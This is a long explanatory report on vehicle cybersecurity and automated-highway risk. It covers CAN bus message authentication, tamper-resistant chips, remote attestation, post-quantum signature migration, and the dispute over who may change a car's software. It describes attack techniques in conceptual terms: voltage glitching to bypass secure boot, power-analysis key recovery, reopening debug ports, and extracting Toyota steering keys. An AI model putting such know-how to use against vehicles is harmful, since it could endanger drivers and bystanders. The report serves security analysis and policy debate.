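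A highway has fewer alternative routes than a street grid. In the earlier example with a 1.5-second headway, three lanes carry about 58 cars per kilometre. If 10 percent of them stopped at random, the formula gives a 5 percent chance that they would block all three lanes somewhere in a 10 km stretch. If 30 percent stopped, the chance would be 78 percent. A blockage needs a stopped car in every lane, so tripling the share of stopped cars makes each possible blockage 27 times as likely. The true figures would be higher, since a car at 108 km/h needs far more than 14 metres to weave between stopped cars.

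### What the defences leave open

Vivek and colleagues suggest dividing connected cars among separate networks. If a city had 20 networks with 5 percent of the cars on each, an attacker who broke into one would have less than a 10 percent chance of splitting Manhattan. But if all 20 run the same server software or trust the same supplier, a single flaw can give an attacker access to all of them, which is another form of common-mode failure.

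A gateway that passed only approved messages to the driving controls would have made the Jeep attack much harder. Consumer Watchdog correctly objects that the gateway's own software could have flaws, but an attacker would then have to find two flaws instead of one. The larger problem is that the gateway has to let some dangerous messages through. An ADS has to be able to request hard braking, so an attacker who controls the ADS can request it too.

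Messages on the CAN bus carry no proof of who sent them, and message authentication adds it. The sending ECU uses a secret key to calculate a short code from the message and a counter, and the receiver repeats the calculation. If the codes differ, the receiver ignores the message. With a 24-bit code, a random guess succeeds about once in 17 million attempts, and the counter prevents an attacker from replaying an old message. A hacked radio without the key therefore cannot imitate the brake pedal, but an attacker who controls an ECU that holds the key can still send false commands with valid codes.

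Intrusion detection looks for unusual messages, such as a steering command from a unit that doesn't normally send one. Deciding how to respond to an alarm is the hard part. If a million cars each drive for an hour a day and the detector gives one false alarm per 10,000 hours of driving, there will be 100 false alarms a day. If every alarm stops the car, that means 100 unnecessary stops a day, and an attacker can stop cars just by setting off the detector. On an automated highway, it would be safer for the car to disconnect from the network, increase its following distance and leave at the next exit.

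None of these measures inside the car would have stopped the commands in the Kia or Subaru cases, because they came from the manufacturer's own servers. Curry points out that car companies give employees very broad access by default and rely on trust. A manufacturer could limit how many cars one account can command in an hour, require a second person's approval to exceed that limit, and notify owners when someone new gains access to their car. An attacker who controls the server could get around those limits unless the cars also check for the second approval.

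UN Regulation 155 is the main international rule on vehicle cybersecurity. It has the same start dates as Regulation 156 on updates and also begins with an audit of the manufacturer's procedures, which leads to a certificate valid for up to three years. For each vehicle type, the manufacturer must then assess the risks, including those from suppliers, and show that it has tested its protections. The regulation's list of threats includes attacks on the manufacturer's servers. After the sale, the manufacturer must watch for attacks and report to the authority at least once a year.

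The rule led Porsche to stop selling its petrol Macan in the European Union in 2024, because the car's older electronics did not comply. But cars already on the road can stay in use. The regulation requires manufacturers to deal with new threats in a reasonable time and sets no deadline in days. Assessments cover one manufacturer and one vehicle type at a time, so the regulation does not limit how many cars a single hack may affect, which is the number that matters most on an automated highway.

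### No criminal mass takeover so far

No criminal is publicly known to have taken control of large numbers of moving cars. A 2019 Consumer Watchdog report warned that a rush-hour attack could kill about 3,000 people, but that figure comes from an imagined scenario. The report describes every high-profile car hack up to then as a harmless demonstration involving a single vehicle.

Fifteen years without such an attack is decent evidence that it is difficult, unprofitable or both. Carscoops' *The Car-Hacking Threat Is Real, Just Not The One Hollywood Sold You*, published in July 2026, argues that attackers would have to defeat several layers of security and even then probably could not drive a car as a person does. It describes data theft and the disabling of whole fleets as more realistic threats. Criminals also have easier ways to make money from the industry. The attackers who broke into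 Jaguar Land Rover's computers in 2025 stopped its factories for weeks without affecting cars on the road.

In 2010, a former employee of a car dealer in Austin, Texas, disabled cars in bulk by using a colleague's account on a web service for immobilising the cars of customers who were behind on their payments. More than 100 people found that their cars would not start or that the horns would not stop. He needed no technical skill, because the service already had the command he wanted.

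Those cars were mostly parked, and their owners missed a day of work. Operators of driverless cars need a command that works on moving vehicles. Waymo used one to tell its fleet to pull over during the San Francisco blackout. An attacker who gained access to such a command could stop the fleet without hacking the steering or brakes of any car.

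## Can control chips be made tamperproof?

No known chip can hold out indefinitely against a skilled attacker with physical access to it. A car's owner already has that access, while an outsider must first find a way into the car. Tamper-resistant design can still make tampering expensive, leave evidence of it and confine the damage to one car. Confining the damage matters most on an automated highway, because a secret that works in every car of a model is far more dangerous than one that works in a single car.

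### Why a car is a hard case

Anderson and Kuhn (1996) argue in *Tamper Resistance* that the critical question is whether an attacker can get unsupervised access to a device. Banks kept the computers that checked PINs inside a kind of safe. A service engineer could have disabled the safe's alarm on one visit and taken the cryptographic keys on the next, but the banks accepted this risk because they watched the room and controlled the visits.

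A private car's owner may keep it for 15 years with nobody supervising access to its chips. The owner may be the attacker, perhaps to get paid features for free, make a repair the manufacturer blocks or install different driving software. They can buy ECUs of the same model from a scrapyard and ruin several while practising. Chips would be easier to protect on a highway open only to fleets, since the operator would own the cars and inspect them at its depots.

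Early pay-TV cards show how an owner can defeat a remote command without breaking any encryption. Broadcasters switched off unpaid channels by radio, but some subscribers blocked the electrical contact that the card needed to record the change. They could then cancel their subscriptions and keep watching. Similarly, a car will not receive a remote restriction if its driver disconnects the antenna. An automated highway could address this by admitting only cars with a recent signed update.

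Anderson and Kuhn also tested chipmakers' claims. A European signals agency had described one family of Dallas Semiconductor chips as the most secure on general sale. One version had a metal layer meant to erase the keys if anyone probed through it. Kuhn bypassed the layer by exploiting the way the chip exchanged encrypted instructions with its external memory. The work took less than three months in a student laboratory, with an ordinary computer and about $300 of other equipment.

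A senior official at a military agency told Anderson and Kuhn that protection can at most delay a capable attacker and make the attack more expensive. Even nuclear weapons need more than chips for protection. Their designers bury the code locks deep inside the weapon and add mechanisms that destroy the codes, and armed forces guard the weapon. A carmaker could not protect a brake computer in all these ways.

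### Locks on the software and the keys

Secure boot is meant to ensure that a chip runs only the manufacturer's software. When the chip starts, it runs a small program that the factory built in permanently. This program checks the signature on the next program before starting it, that program checks the one after, and so on up to the operating system. If an attacker alters any program in the chain, the check on that program should fail.

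The permanent first program is also a weakness, because nobody can repair it. *Jailbreaking an Electric Vehicle in 2023* (Werling, Kühnapfel and colleagues, 2023) mentions a flaw of this kind in AMD's processors, and the chipmaker could fix it only in future chips. Secure boot also takes time, and a driver expects the steering to work as soon as the car starts. Many ECUs therefore check a program's signature only when they install it.

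Engineers use a debug port to read and change a chip's memory during development. The manufacturer normally locks the port before selling the car, since anyone who can use it can copy the software and look for cryptographic keys. But the chip usually enforces the lock with a check, so an attacker who can make the chip skip that check may be able to reopen the port.

A security module is a small separate processor, often on the same chip as the main processor, that keeps the keys in its own memory. To authenticate a message, the main processor sends it to the module and gets back a code, but never receives the key. An attacker who takes over the main processor therefore cannot copy the key, but may still be able to get valid codes from the module.

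The equipment around a secure chip also has to be secure. Wouters, Gierlichs and Preneel (2021) found in *My other car is your car* that the Tesla Model X key fob contained a security chip with a high official certification, next to a Bluetooth chip that did not properly check the signatures on its own updates. The Bluetooth chip could send commands to the security chip.

Message authentication between ECUs protects against someone who reaches the car's wiring. *Gone in a Minute or So* describes a case in which thieves apparently stole a Toyota RAV4 by unplugging a headlight and sending false messages through its connector, and the car's immobiliser did not stop them. Authentication would have made those messages useless without the cryptographic key. However, the usual method uses the same key to create and check each authentication code, so a thief can take the key from either the sender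 or the receiver.

### Reading a key from the power supply

A chip's power use varies slightly with the data it is processing. An attacker who records the power use while the chip works with a secret key can test guesses about the key one small piece at a time. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, far too many to try. But if each of its 16 bytes affects the power use separately, the attacker needs to test only 256 values per byte, or 4,096 in total.

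The effect is faint, so the attacker has to average many recordings. Random noise in the average shrinks with the square root of the number of recordings, so if a designer makes the noise ten times stronger, the attacker needs 100 times as many. The extra noise may not be enough protection, because an ECU that authenticates 100 messages a second provides 360,000 recordings an hour. Designers can also mix random numbers into the calculation, so that the power use no longer follows the key directly, or change the key before an attacker can collect enough recordings.

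An attacker can make the processor skip or garble one instruction by very briefly dropping the chip's supply voltage. If that instruction would have rejected an unsigned program, the program runs. Most attempts do nothing useful or crash the chip, so attackers automate the process and keep trying.

If one attempt in 10,000 works and each takes a second, the attack will succeed after 2.8 hours on average. If the chip checks the signature twice, at unpredictable times, and the attacker must defeat each check independently, the chance falls to one in 100 million and the average time rises to about three years. Anderson and Kuhn suggested this kind of duplication in 1996, when specialists already knew about voltage attacks.

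Some chips reset themselves or erase their keys when sensors detect an abnormal voltage or temperature, or an opened case. The difficulty is false alarms. Anderson and Kuhn describe a smartcard with a detector for an abnormally slow clock signal. Ordinary fluctuations at power-up set it off so often that the card's operating system stopped using the detector.

A car exposes its chips to cold, heat, vibration and a voltage that dips when the engine starts. If a tamper sensor gave one false alarm per 1,000 car-years, a fleet of a million cars would have almost three a day. If the sensor erased the keys, the affected ECU could no longer check or send authenticated messages, and the repair would probably need a workshop. According to Toyota's service bulletin *ECU Security Key Writing* (2020), certain replacement ECUs cannot communicate with the rest of the car until a technician writes a security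 key to them. On an automated highway, it would be safer to record the alarm, let the car finish its trip and refuse it entry next time.

### Two Tesla computers

Tesla's cars are a good test of these defences because the company greatly improved its security. In 2014, the cars had fixed passwords and did not check software signatures, according to Werling and colleagues, a team mostly from the Technical University of Berlin. By 2023, the infotainment computer had a complete chain of checks from the processor to the operating system.

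The team defeated the first check by disturbing the processor's voltage, which made it accept a false key. The altered software then passed the later checks. Because the weakness is in the hardware, neither Tesla nor AMD can fix it with an update.

Other parts of the design limited the damage. The effect disappeared when the computer restarted, so an owner would have to repeat the attack each time. A separate computer, the gateway, stored the list of features the owner had paid for and required Tesla's signature for the important changes. The researchers could switch on the heated rear seats only because their version of the gateway did not protect that setting. Tesla told them that it had started requiring a signature for that change in a 2022 release.

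They also extracted the keys to the owner's stored data, such as contacts and places visited, and the credentials that identify the car to Tesla's servers. The servers use these credentials to determine which services a car may have.

Later that year, members of the team attacked the Autopilot computer, which runs Tesla's driver assistance, in a similar way. They gained full control of it and extracted its code, user data and a key unique to that computer, according to CCC's *Back in the Driver's Seat* (2023), the programme entry for their talk at a hackers' congress. Keysight (2024), a maker of test equipment, reports that the team built its own hardware to disturb the voltage. Other researchers defeated the secure boot of an Nvidia chip that both Tesla and Mercedes-Benz used, so a weakness in one chip can affect several makes.

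The Berlin team also argued that protecting Tesla's code from competitors can work against the public interest, because the same protection keeps outsiders from getting camera recordings that could help them investigate a crash.

### A Toyota steering unit

Openpilot is an open-source driver-assistance program that works with more than 250 car models. It steers by replacing the commands from the car's own camera. In 2020, some new Toyotas began to authenticate those commands, so openpilot could no longer steer them.

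Greg Hogan, who works for the company behind openpilot, and Willem Melching, a security consultant, describe in *My Car, My Keys* how they got the keys. They bought a power-steering unit in March 2022 and got past the lock on its debug port by disturbing the voltage, using less than $10 of equipment. By November they had a copy of its software, which they studied for more than 250 hours. They published their method in March 2024, and Hackaday covered it that month in *Extracting SecOC Keys from a 2021 Toyota RAV4 Prime* (2024).

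The message authentication worked as intended. Each car had its own message key and its own master key for changing it, so the keys from the dismantled unit were useless in any other car. But the unit had no security module and kept the keys in ordinary memory. Toyota's design also let workshop equipment upload a short piece of code to help install updates, and many cars shared the key that protected this code. Once the researchers had that key, they could run their own code on other steering units and read out each car's key without opening the units.

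Newer units have a security module, so the message keys are no longer in readable memory. Hogan and Melching found that the shared key for uploaded code was still in readable memory. According to optskug's *Toyota's Sword in Rock situation*, a guide by and for owners, the method worked as of August 2026 on some Toyotas, including the 2021–2023 RAV4 Prime and many American-built Siennas, but generally not on cars with security modules. The guide shows the whole process for one car in 18 minutes.

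In mid-2026, an owner got around the module another way, by altering the steering unit's own software so that it no longer checked the authentication codes. The module still protected the key, but steering commands no longer needed it. Owners report that openpilot can now steer a 2024 RAV4 Prime and a 2026 Chinese-built Sienna, but these reports cover very few cars. A failed attempt can leave the steering unit needing replacement. After a successful one, the unit will presumably accept steering commands from anyone else who reaches the car's internal network.

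A steering unit that checked its software at every start would have rejected the alteration. Hogan and Melching had recommended this check, along with public-key signatures for updates and separate keys for different messages. They also recommended limiting what each key can do. A steering unit needs to check the camera's commands but never create them, so its security module could block the key for those commands from being used to create codes. An attacker who took over the steering unit could then not use its module to imitate the camera.

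### One key for a million cars

Suppose a laboratory spends $500,000 to extract the key from one car. If a million cars of that model share the key, the attack costs 50 cents per car. If each car has its own key, the $500,000 yields the key to only one car, and the laboratory must repeat the extraction for each additional car.

The next car will take less work, because the laboratory now knows the method. In the Toyota case, the time fell from hundreds of hours to 18 minutes. Even at that rate, a million cars would take 300,000 hours, or 34 years without a break, and somebody would have to visit each one. Giving each car its own key loses much of this advantage if an attacker can extract the keys remotely, for instance with malicious software already running elsewhere in the car.

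The two cases show how much depends on what the extracted secret does:

| What someone reads from one car | Shared with other cars? | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Toyota's message key | No | False steering commands in that car |
| Toyota's key for uploaded code | Yes, with many | Running code on other cars' steering units |
| Tesla's server credentials | No | Posing as that car to Tesla's servers |
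| A public key for checking updates | Usually | Nothing alone, because it cannot create signatures |

Convenience is a poor reason for cars to share secret keys, since a million separate 16-byte keys take up only 16 MB. The manufacturer then has to protect the key database, because anyone who copies it has every car's key. Anderson and Kuhn recommend public-key methods because they reduce the number of universal secrets to a few, which a company can guard much better than secrets stored in chips in its customers' cars.

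They also advise designers to assume that attackers will break into a moderate number of devices, and to make sure that this is not a disaster for the whole system. For a highway operator, this means treating every car as possibly hostile. A server should let a car use its credentials to report its own position and fetch its own updates, but never to send commands to other cars.

### Checking a car's software from outside

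With remote attestation, a chip proves to a server which software it is running. As the computer starts, it calculates a hash of each program before running it and adds the result to a protected register:

new register value = hash(old register value, hash of the program)

The register's final value depends on every program and their order. A program that starts later cannot set the register to a value it chooses. The server sends the car a random number, and the chip signs this number together with the register value, using a key that never leaves the chip. The server checks the signature and compares the register value with its list of values for approved software. The random number prevents the car from reusing an old answer.

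That list is manageable if each ECU reports separately. For a car with ten ECUs and three approved versions of each, it needs 30 entries. If the car reported a single value for all its ECUs, the list would need 59,049 entries, one for each combination.

Attestation covers only the programs that the computer loaded at startup, so the register does not change if an attacker breaks into one of them later. A thief who extracts the signing key can also forge a valid report on a laptop while the car runs different software. This risk is realistic because the Berlin team has extracted protected keys, though a server might notice if the same car appeared in two places.

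The check should happen at the highway entrance so that a car does not depend on a server to keep driving. A car that fails the check can take another road.

### Cars outlast their cryptography

A car designed in 2026 might go on sale in 2029 and still be on the road in 2044. Either the signature method for its updates has to remain secure until then, or the manufacturer has to be able to replace that method.

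Most digital signatures today use RSA or elliptic curves, which a large quantum computer could break. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026), a report from NIST, the US standards agency, sets out how to replace them. It advises against using either method after 2030, at any key size, according to *NIST IR 8547 Final* (Ivezic, 2026). A US executive order of June 2026, which like the report is not aimed at cars, sets a 2031 deadline for signatures on the most important systems.

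The problem became more urgent in December 2026. On 2 December, three US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use, though the agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. One of them, the National Security Agency (NSA), told operators of classified and military networks to find and remove several methods, including some that companies widely use to sign software. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, note that the NSA did not say in its guidance that anyone had broken or weakened these methods. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, reports that on 3 December a senior official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) confirmed that the discovery was new and valid but would not name the algorithms.

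Specialists disagree about what this means, and the public statements are not enough to settle the question. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought, and that RSA and larger curves are only a stopgap. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, because the NSA's older guidance already called for larger curves or RSA keys of at least 3,072 bits. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, adds that the NSA usually recommends one algorithm of each kind, so leaving one out does not imply that it is insecure.

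The answer matters to carmakers because the main standards for signed radio messages between cars rely on 256-bit curves, which are also a normal choice for signing updates. If Valsorda is right, someone who knows the new method might be able to calculate a manufacturer's private key from the public key in any of its cars, then sign software for the whole fleet without stealing anything. Dividing the keys among several roles, as Uptane does, would not help much if every role's keys used the same weak signature method.

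Replacement cryptographic algorithms exist, and NIST (2026) remains confident in its new standards and wants organisations to speed up the change aggressively. NIST's *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* (2025) describes the general skill they need, which is replacing algorithms in software, hardware and firmware while systems keep running. The NCSC warns in *Cryptographic agility* (2026) that cryptography is now developing faster than people are used to.

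To switch cars to a new signature method, the manufacturer must first send an update, signed with the old method, that enables them to check the new one. It then signs each update with both methods for a while, and finally has the cars reject the old signature. The first step has to happen while the old method is still secure, because once it is broken, a car that relies on it cannot distinguish the manufacturer's rescue update from an attacker's imitation.

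Some checks are stored in permanent memory and cannot be changed. If the car's updating software uses the new method, it can still block a forged update before the update reaches the chip, but somebody with physical access may be able to bypass that software. The NSA warns that organisations that buy equipment without the new protection may have to make expensive hardware replacements. A recall to replace chips in a million cars would take far longer than an over-the-air update.

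The new signatures are also much larger. A signature from the smallest version of ML-DSA, NIST's main new signature standard, takes 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for a typical elliptic-curve signature. This makes little difference to a software update of several hundred megabytes, but it matters for radio messages. If 50 cars within range of each other send ten signed messages a second each, the old signatures need about 0.26 megabits a second and the new ones almost 10, which is more than the 6 megabits a second common for vehicle radios. Cars would have to sign less often, use a different method or get faster radios.

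The codes on messages between ECUs are more secure. Toyota's use AES, a different kind of cipher in which both sides share a secret key. In July 2026, an AI model improved the best attack on a weakened form of AES-128 with seven of its ten rounds, according to *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026). Even this attack needs 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages, which would take more than 10¹⁸ years to collect at a million messages a second.

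### Genuine chips with faulty software

A car can do the wrong thing even when nobody has tampered with its chip. Waymo's robotaxis were running the company's own software when they drove into closed lanes, and a false signal in front of a camera can mislead a car without any access to the chip. Better hardware can at least keep some software faults from spreading.

Neumann's 2016 column in *Communications of the ACM* gives the example of CHERI, a processor design he helped to develop, from Cambridge University and the research institute SRI International. Programs find data through pointers, which on an ordinary processor are just numbers giving a place in memory. A faulty program can calculate the wrong number and overwrite something else. A CHERI pointer also contains the range of memory it may reach and what the program may do there, and the hardware prevents programs from forging pointers.

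Suppose a radio program sets aside 64 bytes for a message, and an attacker sends 80. On an ordinary processor, the last 16 bytes might overwrite data belonging to another part of the program, a common way for attackers to take control of a program. A CHERI processor stops the program when it tries to write byte 65. Engineers can also divide software into compartments that have no pointers to each other's memory, so an attacker who takes over the media player cannot directly alter the steering software on the same computer.

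Stopping a faulty program is not always safe. A music player can restart, but braking software needs a backup that takes over immediately, which the designer has to provide. CHERI also cannot block a harmful command that a compartment is allowed to send, such as an unnecessary request for hard braking. It has been slow to reach products, partly because manufacturers need new processors and have to adapt and retest their software. Arm, which designs most of the world's phone processors, has built a prototype.

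For a small piece of software, a formal proof can show that the program meets its written specification for every possible input, not just the ones tested. Engineers have done this for seL4, an operating system core that keeps programs separate. In an American military project, seL4 ran on an unmanned helicopter, and professional attackers who started with control of one software compartment could not reach the flight controls.

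In the earlier car-following example, disturbances fade only if k1·h² + 2·k2·h is at least 2. To guard against bad remote settings, engineers could prove that a small program in each car rejects any combination of gains and headway that fails this condition, even one the manufacturer has signed. The program would reject the 1.0-second headway, which gives a sum of 1.5, and accept the original 1.5-second headway.

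Such a proof would assume that the processor carries out its instructions correctly, which a voltage disturbance prevents. It would also depend on the specification. If the engineers left out the sensor delay, which makes even the 1.5-second headway slightly too short, the program would meet its specification and still let the lane become unstable.

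## Who may change how a vehicle behaves?

A program that rejects dangerous settings still leaves open who may choose among the safe ones and who may replace the program. Manufacturers, owners, repairers, fleet operators, makers of add-on software and safety regulators all have a claim to that authority. Lawmakers wrote most existing rules for cars with a human driver, who can correct a bad change and is usually responsible for the result.

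### The manufacturer

A manufacturer holds the signing keys and runs the servers, so it keeps all four remote powers after selling the car. In April 2026, Tesla used them against owners who had unlocked its "Full Self-Driving" driver assistance in countries that had not approved it. Electrek's *Tesla cracks down on FSD hacking devices, remotely shuts down access* describes the module they used, which costs about €500, plugs into the CAN bus and bypasses the regional lock. Owners in Europe, South Korea, China and Turkey reported that Tesla had woken their cars remotely, found the module and removed the feature. Their screens showed a message that the car had detected "an unauthorized third-party device", according to Carscoops. In China the ban was permanent, even for owners who had paid for the feature.

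Tesla also warned owners that they were fully liable for any crash while using a module, and that it could refuse warranty repairs even if the module had not caused the damage. American warranty law, however, generally requires manufacturers to show that an added part caused the fault. South Korea's government treats the modules as illegal modifications, and owners there risk two years in prison or a fine of 20 million won, about $13,200.

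Tesla's best argument is that driver assistance can endanger strangers if nobody has validated it for a country's roads, and that regulators may hold the company responsible. Electrek accepts this and thinks the removal was right, but objects that Tesla can inspect a car and permanently take away a paid feature before the owner knows. The permanence is hard to defend on safety grounds, because blocking the feature until the owner removed the module would have dealt with the immediate danger. A lifetime ban is a punishment, and Tesla could impose it without a court's approval. Basenor's *Tesla Reactivating FSD for Users Banned Over CAN Bus Hacks* (2026) reports that some owners regained the feature in August, but its only evidence is a Tesla enthusiast's social media post.

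Manufacturers also use remote control to make money. In 2025, Volkswagen sold some ID.3 electric cars in Britain with 201 horsepower and charged £16.50 a month for the full 228. The same year, an update from the Chinese company Xiaomi cut its SU7 Ultra from 1,548 horsepower to about 900 until the owner had driven a qualifying lap on a racetrack. Xiaomi presented the limit as a safety measure, then withdrew it after owners protested. Both limits changed how fast the car could accelerate, and other drivers would have had trouble telling which limit was commercial and which was for safety.

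The law mostly treats changes to a vehicle's behavior as a matter of contract. In January 2026, Tesla announced that it would stop selling "Full Self-Driving" outright and offer it only for a monthly fee (Bove, 2026, *Customers lament Tesla's move toward monthly fees for self-driving cars*). A subscriber has weaker grounds for complaint when a feature disappears, because the company never promised in the contract to keep it. New York has started to limit the practice. In November 2026, its governor signed a law against recurring fees for hardware already in the car, such as heated seats and remote start (Walford, 2026, *NY Unlocks & Bans Added Subscription Fees for Pre-Installed Builtin Heated Seats*).

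### The owner

Owners have unlimited physical access to their cars, which was enough to defeat the locks on some Toyota steering units. In the United States, copyright law is one of the main legal obstacles to owners changing their car's software. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits breaking a digital lock that protects a copyrighted work, including the software in a car. The Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions every three years, and one from 2015 lets owners break these locks to diagnose, repair or lawfully modify a vehicle. The Librarian extended it in 2018 to people who do the work on an owner's behalf, and in 2024 added an exemption for the data a vehicle records and transmits.

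The exemption removes only the copyright obstacle. An owner who disables emissions controls still breaks the Clean Air Act. The Librarian also cannot legalise the sale of tools for breaking the locks, so the exemption is most useful to people who can make their own. A recent case about medical devices strengthened the legal basis for such exemptions. In September 2026 a federal appeals court ruled that using copyrighted software to repair the devices is fair use, and rejected two industry groups' attempt to make the Library of Congress change its rules, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Fair Use Repairs On Med Device Software*.

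Federal safety law prohibits manufacturers, dealers and repair businesses from knowingly disabling equipment that a car needs to meet a federal safety standard. The prohibition does not cover owners working on their own cars, though they are still subject to state law and could be sued.

The strongest argument for letting owners change how their vehicles behave is that they otherwise depend on a company that can change its interests or go out of business. Fisker's customers had to organise their own support after the company went bankrupt, and they could have done little if their cars had accepted only software signed by Fisker.

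### The independent repairer

Mechanics need access to a car's computers even for mechanical work, such as freeing an electrically operated handbrake or matching a replacement part to the car. Wiens, Proctor and O'Reilly (2026), in *Closing Shop*, estimate that about one in five repairs at independent American shops needs the manufacturer's software. Buying it, downloading it, logging in and waiting take a median of 1.25 hours per repair. They put the national loss at 83 million hours a year, worth about $12 billion. In their survey, 88 percent of mechanics had turned away a repair in the past year because they lacked software.

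All three campaign for repair rights. The national figure assumes that the shops they surveyed are typical and that mechanics do nothing else while they wait. Stratmann (2026), in *Trump backs the freedom to fix. Now Congress must act*, an opinion piece that also supports repair rights, cites a $3.1 billion annual cost to the shops. The case for repairers does not depend on either total. Wiens and colleagues calculate that more than a million Americans live over 100 miles from the nearest Nissan dealer, so an independent repairer may be the only practical option for a driver there.

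Massachusetts has tried to give repairers wireless access as well. In 2020, 75 percent of its voters approved a law that requires any car with a wireless data link to have a standardised, open platform through which owners and independent shops can connect to the car directly. The law also bars manufacturers from requiring their authorisation for access to the onboard diagnostics.

The carmakers' trade association sued, and Bigelow (2026) describes the dispute in *First Circuit Appears Skeptical About Aspects of Mass. Data Law*. The association argues that no such platform exists, so the law in effect prohibits carmakers from controlling access to safety systems and conflicts with federal law. The state replied that carmakers could comply by switching off the wireless link in cars sold in Massachusetts, as two had done. A federal judge ruled for the state in February 2025. The carmakers said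 the decision would introduce security risks (WBUR, 2025). Secure Repairs, a group of security specialists who support repair rights, backed a brief arguing that the law is compatible with federal safety and cybersecurity rules.

At the appeal hearing in February 2026, one judge was "troubled" by the idea of disabling the link, which can itself improve safety. The judges suggested mediation to find a technical solution, but the state's attorney general declined, partly because her office cannot rewrite a statute. The court had not ruled by late August, according to *Automotive Right to Repair Proceeds Cautiously While Awaiting First Circuit Decision* (Bigelow and Wilson, 2026). Maine's voters passed a similar law in 2023. In April 2026, the state amended it to create a commission to oversee compliance and to give carmakers until September 2027 to deploy the platform. Carmakers are challenging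 that law too.

A plausible solution is to require repairers to connect from close to the car, for example over Bluetooth. NHTSA accepted this version of the Massachusetts law in August 2023, two months after telling carmakers not to comply with the law because an attacker might use open remote access to steer or brake many cars. Having to stand near the car is little trouble for a mechanic, but it prevents an attacker from reaching a million cars from one place.

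Congress has been moving towards a narrower right. The REPAIR Act, a 2025 bill, would have given owners and their chosen repairers the same data as dealers, including data sent wirelessly. According to CollisionWeek's *U.S. House Energy and Commerce Codifies Industry MOUs* (2026), a House committee replaced it on 21 May 2026 with a measure that drops wireless access but turns two voluntary industry agreements on repair information into law, enforceable by the Federal Trade Commission. The dealers' association NADA had objected to giving outsiders access to wireless systems that connect directly to the brakes. This is a good objection only if the link can send commands rather than just read fault codes.

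The committee approved the wider vehicle bill by 48 votes to 1. Legis1 reports that the lone opponent was from Massachusetts, where members feared that courts might interpret the bill as overriding the state's law. The committee's chairman denied that it would. Supporters hoped to attach the bill to a new highway funding law before the current funding runs out on 11 December, but *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill* (Wilson, 2026) shows that the funding legislation was still in dispute on 18 November. In a June memorandum, the president told the Environmental Protection Agency to clarify which repairs owners may make. Repair advocates called the memorandum insufficient, according to Carscoops' *The White House Wants To Make It Easier To Fix Your Own* (2026).

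### The fleet operator

A robotaxi company avoids many of these disputes by owning its cars. Within the terms of its operating permit, it can change their settings, choose when to install new software and inspect them at its depots. It has less control over cars it buys from another company. For example, it may be able to lower every car's top speed but still need the manufacturer to sign a new brake program. Wireless repair data is useful to fleet operators as well as dealers. Wiens and colleagues note that truck operators already use it to spot faults early and have the parts waiting.

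The best argument for letting a fleet operator decide is that a regulator can hold one company accountable, by questioning it and suspending its permit, far more easily than it can supervise a million owners. But the passengers have no say. Techdirt's *If We're Not Careful, Self-Driving Cars Will Be The Cornerstone* quotes the writer Cory Doctorow, who predicted that riders would have no right to change a robotaxi's software or even monitor it, while its owner could override it. He also thought an insurer might require an emergency control for passengers or prohibit one.

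### openpilot and other add-on software

Openpilot replaces a car's own lane keeping and, on many models, its adaptive cruise control. The owner mounts a small computer with cameras behind the windscreen and connects it to the car's internal network. The result is still a Level 2 system.

Its developer, comma.ai, had planned to sell a finished product for $999. In October 2016, NHTSA ordered the company to explain how the device worked and how it had tested it, with fines of up to $21,000 a day for failing to answer. The order did not ban the device, but George Hotz, the company's founder, cancelled it, saying he would rather build technology than deal with regulators and lawyers. About a month later, he published the software for anyone to use. The inquiry never produced a public finding on whether the device was safe.

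Comma.ai now sells the computer, and owners install the openpilot software themselves. The software's licence describes it as research software, not a product, and makes users responsible for obeying local law. This moves much of the legal risk to the owner but doesn't change how the software steers the car. The United States requires no approval beforehand, but NHTSA could still act if it found a defect, because its authority covers equipment added after purchase.

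Openpilot is better than its legal position might suggest. In 2020 the American testing organisation Consumer Reports scored it above all the carmakers' driver-assistance systems in its test, partly because openpilot monitored whether the driver was paying attention. The score covered the design and how the cars drove, but did not measure crashes. A separate safety program limits how sharply openpilot can steer, accelerate and brake, and the driver can disengage openpilot by pressing the brake pedal.

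Because the code is open, outsiders can inspect it, and owners of older cars can get improvements their manufacturer will never offer. Owners can also remove the safeguards. Comma.ai, an open-source developer, threatens to ban from its servers anyone who uses a version with weakened driver monitoring or steering limits, which it considers dangerous.

### The regulator

Regulators cannot normally send software to a car, but they can make a manufacturer do it. In the United States, NHTSA can investigate a suspected defect and order a recall, which the manufacturer has to carry out free of charge. In early 2022, after two meetings with the agency, Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 cars whose driver assistance could roll slowly through stop signs, and removed the feature with an over-the-air update. This feature was also removed remotely, but the company had to file a public explanation and the agency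 could check the result. NHTSA acts only after the software is on the road, though, and a fault can last a long time, as Waymo's repeated recalls show.

European authorities have more control beforehand. A manufacturer needs approval for each type of vehicle and, under UN Regulation 156, for some later updates. If cars prove unsafe, authorities can order recalls, and the European Commission can fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 per vehicle. The disadvantage is that approval can be slow. Approval of Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" through the Dutch vehicle authority had been delayed repeatedly by April 2026, and in Electrek's view, this is why many owners who had already paid for it turned to the unlocking modules.

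China regulates updates according to their effect. Manufacturers must file every update with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. They can then release it if it does not affect safety, emissions, energy use or theft protection. An update that changes the car's approved specifications first needs a new product approval, and one that adds or changes automated driving at Level 3 or above needs the ministry's permission. Rules issued in February 2025 also require manufacturers to treat an update that repairs a defect as a recall, so that manufacturers cannot fix dangerous faults quietly.

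Chinese authorities are now examining the testing behind those filings more closely. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* lists a year-long enforcement campaign that began in August 2026 and checks whether companies have adequately tested their automated-driving functions. A draft notice from October would add safety assessments for innovative designs and stronger validation of software.

The regulator's best argument is that it represents people who never bought the car or agreed to its terms. Requiring approval before a change suits an automated highway better than relying on recalls afterward, because no driver is there to catch a mistake. But making a manufacturer wait weeks to repair a serious fault would be dangerous. A workable rule could let the manufacturer impose temporary restrictions immediately and require approval only for the permanent repair.

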